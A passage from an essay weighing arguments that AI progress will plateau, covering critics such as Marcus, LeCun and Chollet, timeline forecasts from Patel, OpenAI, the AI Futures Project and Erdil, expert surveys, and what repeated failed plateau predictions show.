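Marcus has moved further towards arguments about money and generality. When OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be a legitimate step towards general intelligence, or could have no generality at all. He complained that nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the method nor the failure rate.

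Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the approach will transfer. The proof needed months of guidance from a gifted mathematician, the proof checker Lean, and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

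METR's results on open-ended tasks support the point about checking. The chess comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models behind the recent proofs belong to families that also write software and control robots.

Marcus's economic argument could hold even if models keep improving. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that profits remain elusive because models are so expensive to train and run, and competition is so strong. He accepts that models may be getting more reliable, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He deserves some credit here, because he warned in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead and that price wars would follow. This is his most relevant argument for the next two years, because if investors came to agree with him, spending would fall, which could slow progress.

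LeCun's objection is about what models trained mainly on text can become. He has since founded a company to build world models, which could succeed even if language models keep improving in the meantime. In 2025, Chollet shortened his estimate of the time to general AI from about ten years to five after seeing models adapt to unfamiliar problems. Neither position is a forecast that capability will be flat in 2027 or 2028.

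### Short and long timelines

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. His forecast depends on AI research behaving like mathematics. However, checking an answer in mathematics takes little time or computing power, while testing a training method can take weeks on thousands of chips.

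OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it said it had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Its 2028 goal is not a neutral forecast, because OpenAI has investors to impress, but a company that expected a plateau would be unlikely to announce such a goal.

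The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using the AI for programming. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, fourteen years away. Full automation is a very high goal, so AI could improve slowly but steadily every year and still take that long to reach it.

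In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a standing panel judged how likely AI was to reach each level of a scale of social impact by 2040. The scale places credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Both experts and superforecasters expected more impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier.

Two older surveys show how much the wording of the question matters. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.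 A researcher could agree with both results and still expect rapid progress through 2028.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have a similar problem. The best-known question on Metaculus is about when a general AI system will first be publicly announced, and the system must be able to assemble a model car, among other things. A delay in robotics would therefore push the date back even if language models kept improving at their present pace. Forecasting a plateau would require a question about how much a measure such as the ECI will rise in a given year.

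### What failed predictions prove

Repeated failure is a good reason to trust a method less. Suppose that a critic with insight into plateaus would be right half the time, and a critic without it would be right a tenth of the time. If you initially think a critic is equally likely to be either kind, four failed predictions reduce the chance that the critic has insight from 50% to about 9%.

That calculation assumes the failures were independent, but they weren't. The reports of November 2024 and the reaction to GPT-5 were both misleading because reinforcement learning was making up for flat gains from pretraining. If we count them as one failure, the chance falls only to 36%. Critics can also avoid a bad record by replacing each test that AI passes with a new one, which Aaronson calls a "neverending shell game". Naming a harder test is reasonable if the critic admits that AI passed the previous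 one.

Even if every past prediction of an AI plateau had been wrong, that would not show that AI will pass the next limit. Chipmakers raised processor clock speeds for decades, past one predicted limit after another, until heat stopped the rapid increase at about 4 gigahertz around 2005. They then put several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept growing, much as reasoning training kept AI progressing when OpenAI's pretraining stalled. But the failure of earlier predictions did not guarantee that chipmakers would find an alternative.

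AI's own record includes a flat period too, since the best ECI score hardly rose in the thirteen months after GPT-4.

The failed predictions also weaken some arguments much more than others. The claim that language models can't produce original mathematics has been disproved, and the claim that progress levels off when pretraining does has failed a clear test. Predictions about running out of data have hardly been tested, because nobody outside the companies knows how close the largest training sets are to the limit. The argument about money has hardly been tested either, because the leading developers have not yet had to keep improving their models on a shrinking budget. According to Stanford's AI Index, total investment in AI fell in 2023, but funding for generative AI surged that year, and spending on data centres has grown quickly since.
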